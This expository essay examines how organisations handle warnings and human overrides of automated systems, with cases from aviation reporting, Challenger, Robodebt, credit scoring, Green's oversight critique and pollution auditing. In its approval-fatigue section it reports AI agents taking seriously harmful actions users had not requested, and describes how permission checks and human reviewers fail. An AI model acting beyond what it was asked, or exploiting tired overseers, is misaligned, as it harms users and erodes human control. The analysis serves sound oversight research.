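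The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more if another organisation received the reports, so it gave that job to NASA, which does aviation research and cannot punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send NASA a safety report online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a detail. NASA time-stamps the strip that carries the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also removes other identifying details and destroys the original report. However, under the FAA's *Aviation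 Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA leaves names in when it passes information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, or information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

In return for filing, the reporter gets limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action, apart from the exceptions for crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a formal finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence provided that four conditions hold:

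- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

These conditions turn just culture into rules a pilot can check before she decides to report. They also give her a selfish reason to file quickly, since the time-stamped strip is her evidence. But the waiver covers only the regulator's penalties and does not restrict what an airline may do to its own employee.

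The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total. Reporting varies greatly by job. In February 2026, pilots at airlines and air-taxi companies sent 4,695 reports, while mechanics sent 260. When analysts see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can correct it. They have issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

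NASA has no direct authority to correct safety problems, so it relies on others to act on its alerts. In one example it gives of a successful alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway edge. In another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and set a date for correcting them. In a third, the airport already knew about the problem and attributed it to a controller's incorrect instruction. NASA selected these cases, so they do not show how often alerts lead to changes.

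The number of reports is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a body that can't punish them, but poor evidence about whether this has made flying safer. NASA says the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA staff do not verify the reports, and the FAA's *Business Rules* says that fewer than 20 per cent of them enter the database. The FAA advises against using the data to measure trends, because awareness and motivation to report differ across aviation, but considers it very useful for spotting hazards. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is not evidence that pilots became more careful.

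Filing a report with the system is also easier than overriding a decision, because the flight is usually over by the time a pilot files and the report delays nobody. The system's record shows that confidentiality and immunity can get people to disclose mistakes, but not that these protections would persuade a pilot to cancel a profitable flight.

### Three reasons for pessimism

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail however good their culture is. In these systems, small faults combine in unforeseen ways (interactive complexity), and trouble spreads faster than people can intervene (tight coupling). People on the spot need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but tight coupling requires central control and strict drills. Perrow thought that no organisation could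 fully provide both.

Aircraft carriers seem to be a counterexample, since authority on them shifts with the pace of operations. But in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in the US nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Officers had reasons to protect their units' reputations, and sometimes treated a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. A good safety record may therefore hide the information an organisation most needs.

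Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described a more gradual process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In his model, an organisation works inside three boundaries. It loses too much money if it crosses the first, gives its staff too much work if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers move away from the first boundary and staff move away from the second, so both push the work towards the third. Well-protected systems have several safeguards, so dropping one rarely causes visible harm. A caseworker who stops opening the tax records to save two minutes may see no bad result for months.

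Psychological safety helps little with this kind of drift, because nobody has noticed anything to report. Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could resist the pressure for long. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn what it is like to work near it. An office could do this by planting files with known errors and telling caseworkers how many they missed.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan shows how a group can come to accept a danger it has noticed. The space shuttle's boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but engineers found such damage after several flights. They analysed it, concluded that enough margin remained and approved further flights. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next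 case. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. She argues that managers were mostly following their own rules, and rejects the popular account that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

### The night before Challenger

The engineers who knew the O-rings best objected to launching Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA. They feared cold would stiffen the rings and recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering supported them.

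The report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, describes how Thiokol reversed its recommendation not to launch. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the original recommendation, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching again. A senior manager then told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

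Nobody had stopped the engineers from speaking. But they now had to show that the launch was unsafe, instead of the usual proof that it was safe, and they could not do that in an evening. They had seen the worst damage on the coldest flight, but also some damage on a warm one. The commission later included the flights without damage and found a much clearer pattern. The rings had shown heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, and on all four flights at 63 degrees or below.

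The people who received the objection also had reasons to dislike it. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. NASA's managers on the call did not tell the officials who made the final launch decision about the dispute, so those officials decided without hearing the objection. After Allan McDonald, a Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch, told the commission about the call, the company took away much of his responsibility. It restored his position after members of Congress protested, and he later led the redesign of the boosters.

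### Robodebt: many warnings, few answers

The errors in Australia's Robodebt notices came from averaging income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the Department of Human Services spread a person's annual income from tax data evenly over 26 fortnights before comparing it with what the person had reported. If a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, the system would assume that she had earned $500 in every fortnight. The department would demand money back unless she could show otherwise.

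Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. Macdonald lists many of the warnings in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023). In 2014 an assistant director was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. Her director shared the concern but felt he had no time. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, objected that the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. Human Services' own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

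In January 2015 Social Services put its objections in writing. A general manager at Human Services forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD", then removed any mention of averaging or the need for new legislation from the draft brief for the minister. Social Services got the point about legislation back into the brief, which the minister signed in February. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March again left out averaging, and included an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change.

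The scheme started with manual processing in July 2015 and moved online a year later. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that people owed nothing. Macdonald quotes her as writing, "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." She escalated the concern to her assistant director and director, and in January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor said. Taylor retired in mid-2017, The Canberra Times reports.

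Lawyers had more authority than Taylor but were not much more effective. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the answer because it might expose the scheme's unlawfulness to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It also inferred that the chief lawyer did not recommend independent advice because she knew senior executives did not want it. The commissioner described the legal teams of both departments as "compromised" (Neilson, 2023, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*). In August 2018 Social Services received a draft opinion from an outside law firm. It paid the invoice but never had the opinion finalised, and the scheme continued for more than another year.

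Outside bodies did not stop the scheme either. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled in one case that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence of a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor applied the reasoning to other people's debts. When the Ombudsman investigated that year, Social Services officials first withheld their 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme. The Ombudsman depended on the departments for information and relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Ministers and officials then cited his report to defend the scheme against criticism.

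The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. That opinion took five weeks to reach the responsible minister. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. According to the Attorney-General's Department, it saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

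The Royal Commission blamed a drive for savings, a feeling that officials should "just get it done" and a culture that discouraged bad news. It concluded that the focus on savings meant stopping "was never an option". One manager admitted being afraid to deliver bad news. The head of the department never received written results from an early trial, in which about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond.

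Later inquiries give a mixed picture of personal blame. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and the former minister, Scott Morrison, but whether they acted corruptly is a narrower question than whether they handled warnings well. SBS reported that a separate inquiry found Campbell had breached the public service code of conduct 12 times and her successor, Renée Leon, 13 times.

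Vaughan's account of honest people getting used to a risk fits only part of this history. Some officials seem to have believed that averaging was an established practice, and better information might have changed their minds. But the inquiries also found deliberate concealment, and warning someone who is hiding a problem may only help them hide it better.

### Channels that work and channels on paper

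Every organisation in this table had some way to raise a concern. They differed in who received it and in what happened if that person did nothing.

| Channel | Who receives the concern | Can the recipient act? | If nobody responds | What happens to the person who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier flight deck | Everyone on deck | Yes | Flights remain suspended | No penalty for an honest mistake |
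| Toyota's cord | Team leader | Yes | The line stops | Pulling the cord is routine |
| Aviation reporting system | NASA | Only by alerting others | The hazard remains | Limited immunity from the regulator |
| Challenger teleconference | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Yes | The launch goes ahead unless someone stops it | McDonald lost responsibilities, then regained them |
| Taylor's warnings | Supervisors, then the head of department | Only at senior level | Debt notices continue | Taylor retired after her warnings went unheeded |

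Protecting people who raise concerns does not ensure that anyone can act on them. Even complete immunity would not have given Taylor's supervisors the power to change the scheme. NASA can't order changes either, but it runs no airline and gains nothing by suppressing a report. The worst arrangement is when the only people who can act are also the people the warning would embarrass. Staff then need someone to report to outside that chain of command, and whistleblower laws can protect them if they have to go outside the organisation.

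A deadline for answering objections also helps, especially if work stops when the deadline is missed. Toyota's team leader has to respond before the car reaches a fixed point. At Human Services, an unanswered objection changed nothing, so delay favoured the people who wanted to continue. Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address this weakness. One would require departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Another would require legal advice about the need for new legislation to accompany a proposal to Cabinet, so that nobody could hide the problem by editing the summary. Neither would guarantee a good answer, since an answer can be prompt and still bad, like the one Thiokol's engineers received in half an hour.

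The benefits office could send suspected system-wide errors to someone outside the team that has the target, pause the affected notices if that person hasn't replied within a week, and tell the caseworker the outcome. Pausing would delay some correct decisions, but managers would probably tolerate that while the pauses were short and rare. Pulling Toyota's cord usually delays production by seconds or minutes, but suspending Robodebt would have threatened billions of dollars in expected savings. Practice with small stops may not prepare an organisation for a very expensive one, which is what safety staff at an AI company would be asking for if they objected to a launch.

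## The view that case-by-case human review should be narrowed

Economists and safety researchers disagree about how to protect the caseworker's override, but both want her to use it when she finds a mistake. Others doubt that more overriding is the right aim. Bank regulators have long worried that loan officers who depart from a credit score whenever they see fit will treat similar applicants differently. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues more broadly that human review of individual outputs is not a dependable safeguard, and that governments should concentrate on whether to use a system at all.

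### How lenders limit overrides

A bank that uses credit scores sets a cut-off, the lowest score at which it will lend given the losses it expects. Staff can still approve an applicant below the cut-off (a low-side override) or refuse one above it (a high-side override). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, explains how to measure both in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007). Suppose 1,000 people apply and 600 score above the cut-off. If staff refuse 30 of those 600 and approve 40 of the other 400, the high-side rate is 5 per cent and the low-side rate is 10 per cent.

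The reasons for overrides matter as much as how many there are. In an informational override, staff have learned something that the score leaves out. In a policy override, they apply a special rule that management has set for certain applications. In an intuitional override, they trust their own judgment over the model's. A caseworker who overrides a system because it counted a one-off payment as regular income is making an informational override, which a colleague can check against the file. An intuitional override is much harder to check and leaves more room for favouritism.

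Regulators' case for keeping overrides rare is partly financial. In *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the same manual, the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off. The bank lends to borrowers the cut-off was meant to exclude and can no longer tell how well the score works.

Fairness is the other concern. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, listed excessive overrides in a bulletin to banks among the misuses of scoring models that its examiners had found. Wayne Rushton, a senior OCC official, said in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* that loan officers who ignore objective findings may rely too much on subjective information and unintentionally break fair-lending rules. He accepted that a bank might override more often to expand one kind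 of lending, as long as it did so evenly.

Banks therefore record overrides and study them. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, from a company that sells credit scores, advises lenders to give every override a reason code and to avoid vague codes such as "miscellaneous". The FDIC expects managers to compare the performance of loans made as exceptions with that of other loans. Banks can't make this comparison for applicants they refused, since those applicants have no loan to repay. If staff refuse many applicants with high scores, FICO suggests approving a small portion of them to find out whether the refusals were warranted.

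Some banks also cap overrides. *Pricing and UW exception management for FL purpose*, a thread on a forum for bankers, includes one contributor's anecdote about a bank that allowed 15 per cent low-side and 10 per cent high-side overrides during a six-month trial of automated underwriting. The bank then compared the results with its expectations and cut the limits to 10 and 5 per cent.

Zero exceptions is not necessarily the right target. According to Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, the Federal Reserve's examination manual treats few exceptions as a mark of strong risk management. But the FDIC lists extremely low or non-existent exceptions as a warning sign, because a policy that nobody needs to depart from may be too general to limit anything.

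A benefits office could copy the reason codes more safely than the caps. A lender usually learns within a couple of years whether a borrower has repaid, and loses its own money if not. An office that wrongly stops a claimant's payments may never find out unless he appeals, and the claimant bears the loss, so the office would have little basis for choosing a cap.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

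Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, which is the caseworker's job. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion over the decision, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All 41 rest on the assumption that people can do what the policy asks, and Green found that they rarely cite evidence for it.

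An agency can easily avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Some laws also let people request human review after a decision, but this puts the burden on those the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to request it.

Green argues that giving reviewers real discretion does not solve the problem, because people are poor at recognising which outputs are wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favoured release, and their departures are often harsher when the defendant is Black.

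Policies on meaningful oversight generally call for reviewers who can override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Judges and many other officials can already override such systems. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, including wrong ones. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and people who see a risk score give more weight to risk than they otherwise would, often without noticing.

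Green thinks a deeper difficulty is that an agency typically buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right can be harder than making one's own.

If reviewers cannot do the job, a policy that relies on them may do harm by making a bad system look safe. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. It required a written list of concerns about the tool and relied on judges' discretion to address them. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have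 no reason to consult it if it may not change any.

Such policies also shift blame to people lower in the organisation. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they chose to put such a tool into use.

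### Evidence before deployment

Green's alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. In the first, an agency must justify its use of the algorithm in writing. Green would forbid some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the system became. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decisions involved depend on individual judgment and how far rigorous, open testing has shown the algorithm to be reliable.

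| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green proposes laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the system. If these don't show that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions, the agency should not adopt it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm, including whether their overrides differ by race.

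In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the system. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how it has responded.

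Under Green's proposal, an agency would assume that its reviewers won't catch errors unless it has evidence that they do, whereas now it can assume that they will until a scandal shows otherwise. For the benefits office, that evidence would be convincing only if caseworkers in the trial had ten minutes per file and a weekly target, because reviewers who do well in a laboratory may do badly under the pressure of a busy week.

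His evidence supports this reversal better than it supports giving up on reviewers. He acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help. He also says that an algorithm needing many overrides should be improved or abandoned. That argument is persuasive when the errors follow a pattern that developers can fix, but less so when a caseworker has learned something by phone that isn't in any database.

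Even flawless reviewers would not resolve all of his objections. They could correct a surveillance system's mistakes but not the injustice of using it, and those corrections would make the system harder to oppose.

### Approval fatigue

AI agents have made the problem worse. An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and often asks permission before taking one. Users approve so many of these requests to keep the work going that they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes it partly to users trying to finish their own work while also acting as the safety check on an agent that produces plans and actions faster than they can read them.

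Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic, which makes the agent, therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the tester saw a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, in place of one request. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

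An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 per cent and let 110 through.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database was at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. The company did examine real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. In these, agents took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. But an AI model graded these sessions, and people who keep manual approval may do different work from people who don't.

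Frequent requests also lead people to turn off the safeguard. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

People review much more actively when they have something substantial to judge. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Many of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites another Anthropic finding, that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users seem to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

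Mitchell and colleagues also worry that over time "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing it herself and so becomes worse at noticing when it is wrong. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes later oversight weaker still. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from users' own accounts and from studies of other activities, such as writing essays with AI, and they present the training loop as a possibility rather than something observed.

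### Fewer requests and other checks

Mitchell and colleagues would keep human reviewers but redesign their job. An organisation would specify what an agent may do without asking, so that requests reach a person only when they need human judgment. The agent would finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Software would check whatever doesn't require judgment. Auditors would later re-examine some decisions and compare the agent's account of its work with the record of what it did.

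A short list of actions would still always need a person. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the check is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave the mode or run the command herself. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

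Lenders divided work between software and staff in a similar way long before AI agents. According to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, most large card issuers automatically approve applicants with high scores, reject those with low ones, and send borderline cases to staff. At the benefits office, review would depend more on the outcome recommended than on a score. Software could continue payments without review, while a caseworker would check every recommendation to stop them.

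Suppose she now handles 240 files in a 40-hour week, at ten minutes each. If software handled three quarters of them, she would have 40 minutes for each of the remaining 60, but only if the office kept its staff. If it also cut three quarters of the caseworkers, those who remained would still have ten minutes per file, and their files would be harder on average. The OCC's *Retail Lending* notes that many bank managers prefer to automate as many applications as possible to save money, so reviewers may well not get the extra time.

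Because nobody examines the automated cases individually, the office would need to sample them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that staff regularly do the task without AI, to keep their skills, and that managers test them with planted errors. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results in performance ratings. A reviewer who expected to be rated this way might again do whatever looked best on the record.

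### Meta's automated risk reviews

In 2025 Meta applied a version of this idea on a large scale. Human reviewers had previously assessed new features and updates for risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of falsehoods, and product teams could not launch without their approval. According to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments and had begun doing so by that spring.

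Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements. Human review is no longer the default. People still review some projects, including ones with new risks, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review.

Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". NPR also pointed to growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap. Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated effort, since people can only do so much in a given time, but said the systems would need human checks. Mitchell and colleagues reason in much the same way when they propose saving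 expert attention for the decisions that need it.

Critics feared that more products would launch faster with less scrutiny. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy, though it does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. The documents also showed Meta considering automation in areas that are hard to call low-risk, including AI safety and risks to young people. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that AI cannot accurately assess such risks at all.

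Several of the critics had left Meta or spoke anonymously, and they described harm they feared rather than harm that had already occurred. Meta said it audits the automated decisions, but NPR's account includes no audit results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system misses more problems than the reviewers did.

The design still has a clear weakness, because the team at Meta that wants to launch a project now decides whether a person reviews it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should be responsible for oversight. Meta could have someone outside the team decide whether a project gets human review, or it could send a random share of the instant decisions to human reviewers.

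Meta's reviews also differed from the caseworker's because each one covered a product change that might reach billions of people. They were closer to the institutional oversight that Green wants to strengthen than to the file-by-file checking he wants to replace. The documents suggest that the change to Meta's review process would affect users in the European Union less, because decisions about products there remain with Meta's Irish headquarters, under stricter rules.

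### Deadlines and budgets at the institutional level

The main objection to moving oversight from case reviewers to the institution is that institutions are under pressure too. An agency that has promised savings has to write the report justifying its own algorithm. Its testers work to a launch date, as do safety staff at an AI developer before a release. Officials got Robodebt past ministers and a Cabinet committee by removing the awkward facts from the papers.

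A careless approval of the whole system also affects every claimant, rather than only those whose files a careless caseworker handles. If the office has dismissed most of its reviewers by then, it has lost the people most likely to notice the mistake.

Green's approach has an advantage when time is short, because an agency decides to adopt a system only once and can spend longer on that decision. A hundred hours of expert work spread over 10,000 files is 36 seconds per file, but the same hours could be enough for a serious test of the system that handles them all. Requiring a published report also helps, because a council can see when the report is missing, whereas nobody can tell from a signature that a caseworker hurried. The advantage shrinks if the supplier updates the system every few weeks, since each major change would need a new test.

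Institutional rules can also become weaker. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, on how banks should test and govern their models. The OCC also withdrew several older documents, including the 1997 bulletin that had warned against excessive overrides. The regulators cited their supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in technology, and said they wanted to fit expectations to each bank's risks. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly, although the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of them. The guidance is not enforceable, so supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it by testing its models less thoroughly.

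## The view that only outside enforcement holds

An organisation that sets its own override policy can also change it. The benefits office might protect good-faith overrides and re-examine a sample of files this year, then drop both next year when its budget shrinks. Green would require the agency to test its algorithm before adopting it, but the agency would pay for those tests from the same budget. People who hold the fourth view conclude that someone who does not share the organisation's targets must have some control over its oversight. They want auditors the organisation did not choose, backed by real penalties, and laws that stop employers from punishing reviewers.

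### Why a careful company can lose

Competition adds to the problem, because a company that reviews its AI carefully loses business to rivals that launch sooner. Suppose two companies sell similar AI products, and each can keep a full review or cut it. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one cuts it, that company launches first and earns 12, while the other earns 6. If both cut it, neither gains a lead, errors drive some customers away, and each earns 8.

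A company earns more by cutting review whatever its rival does. It earns 12 instead of 10 if the rival stays careful, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival cuts review too. Both companies therefore cut it and earn 8, although managers at both would have preferred to stay careful and earn 10. The outcome could change if customers paid more for careful review, but they can rarely see how a company reviews its products.

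A regulator can change the outcome by fining companies that cut the review process. Keeping the process becomes the better choice once the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 2. If the regulator detects one case in five, the fine has to be more than 10. If auditors report every company as compliant, no fine is large enough. Outside enforcement therefore depends on auditors reporting truthfully, and economists have tested ways to get them to do so.

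### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the system for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification.

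Low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. An auditor could undercut its rivals by agreeing on the result in advance and skipping some of the measurements.

With the state pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half the plants at random to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

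- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

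Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. They found 56 per cent of pollutant readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 84 per cent. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent. Most of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

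Under the reform, the gap between the plant compliance rates that auditors and colleges reported shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that weren't paying them. Better auditors joining the reformed scheme therefore can't explain the result. The finding also supports the economists' view of incentives, because the reform changed what auditors gained from honesty without changing their training.

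The reform also reduced pollution itself. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the improvement came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they thought those readings were genuine.

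The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of factories that expected a severe penalty.

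Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They followed the system for only two years, and they warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

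A benefits agency could copy most of this design. An outside body could choose the auditor, pay it from a common fund and have a second team re-examine a fifth of the files the auditor had checked. The design would be harder to use at an AI developer. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant in the same outflow and compare the result with a legal limit, but no comparable limit exists for how likely a model is to deceive its users. Few firms can test the most advanced models, so there would be few auditors to assign at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it surely would at an AI company.

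### What the law protects

The Gujarat reform took away the factories' power to choose and dismiss their auditors. A reviewer inside an organisation can't have the same independence. Her employer still decides her pay and her future, and the law can only restrict what the employer does to her.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives the most direct protection to people who override automated decisions. It applies to digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, that use automated systems to manage the people who work through them. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions, and to give those staff the authority to override those decisions. It also gives them "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment"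 for doing this job. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires an override function but does not protect the employee who uses it.

An overseer who loses her job may still struggle to prove why, because her employer could say it dismissed her for being slow. If a courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed him for using his rights, Article 23 generally makes the platform prove it had another reason. This rule covers people who perform platform work, so it does not help the office employee who oversees the algorithm.

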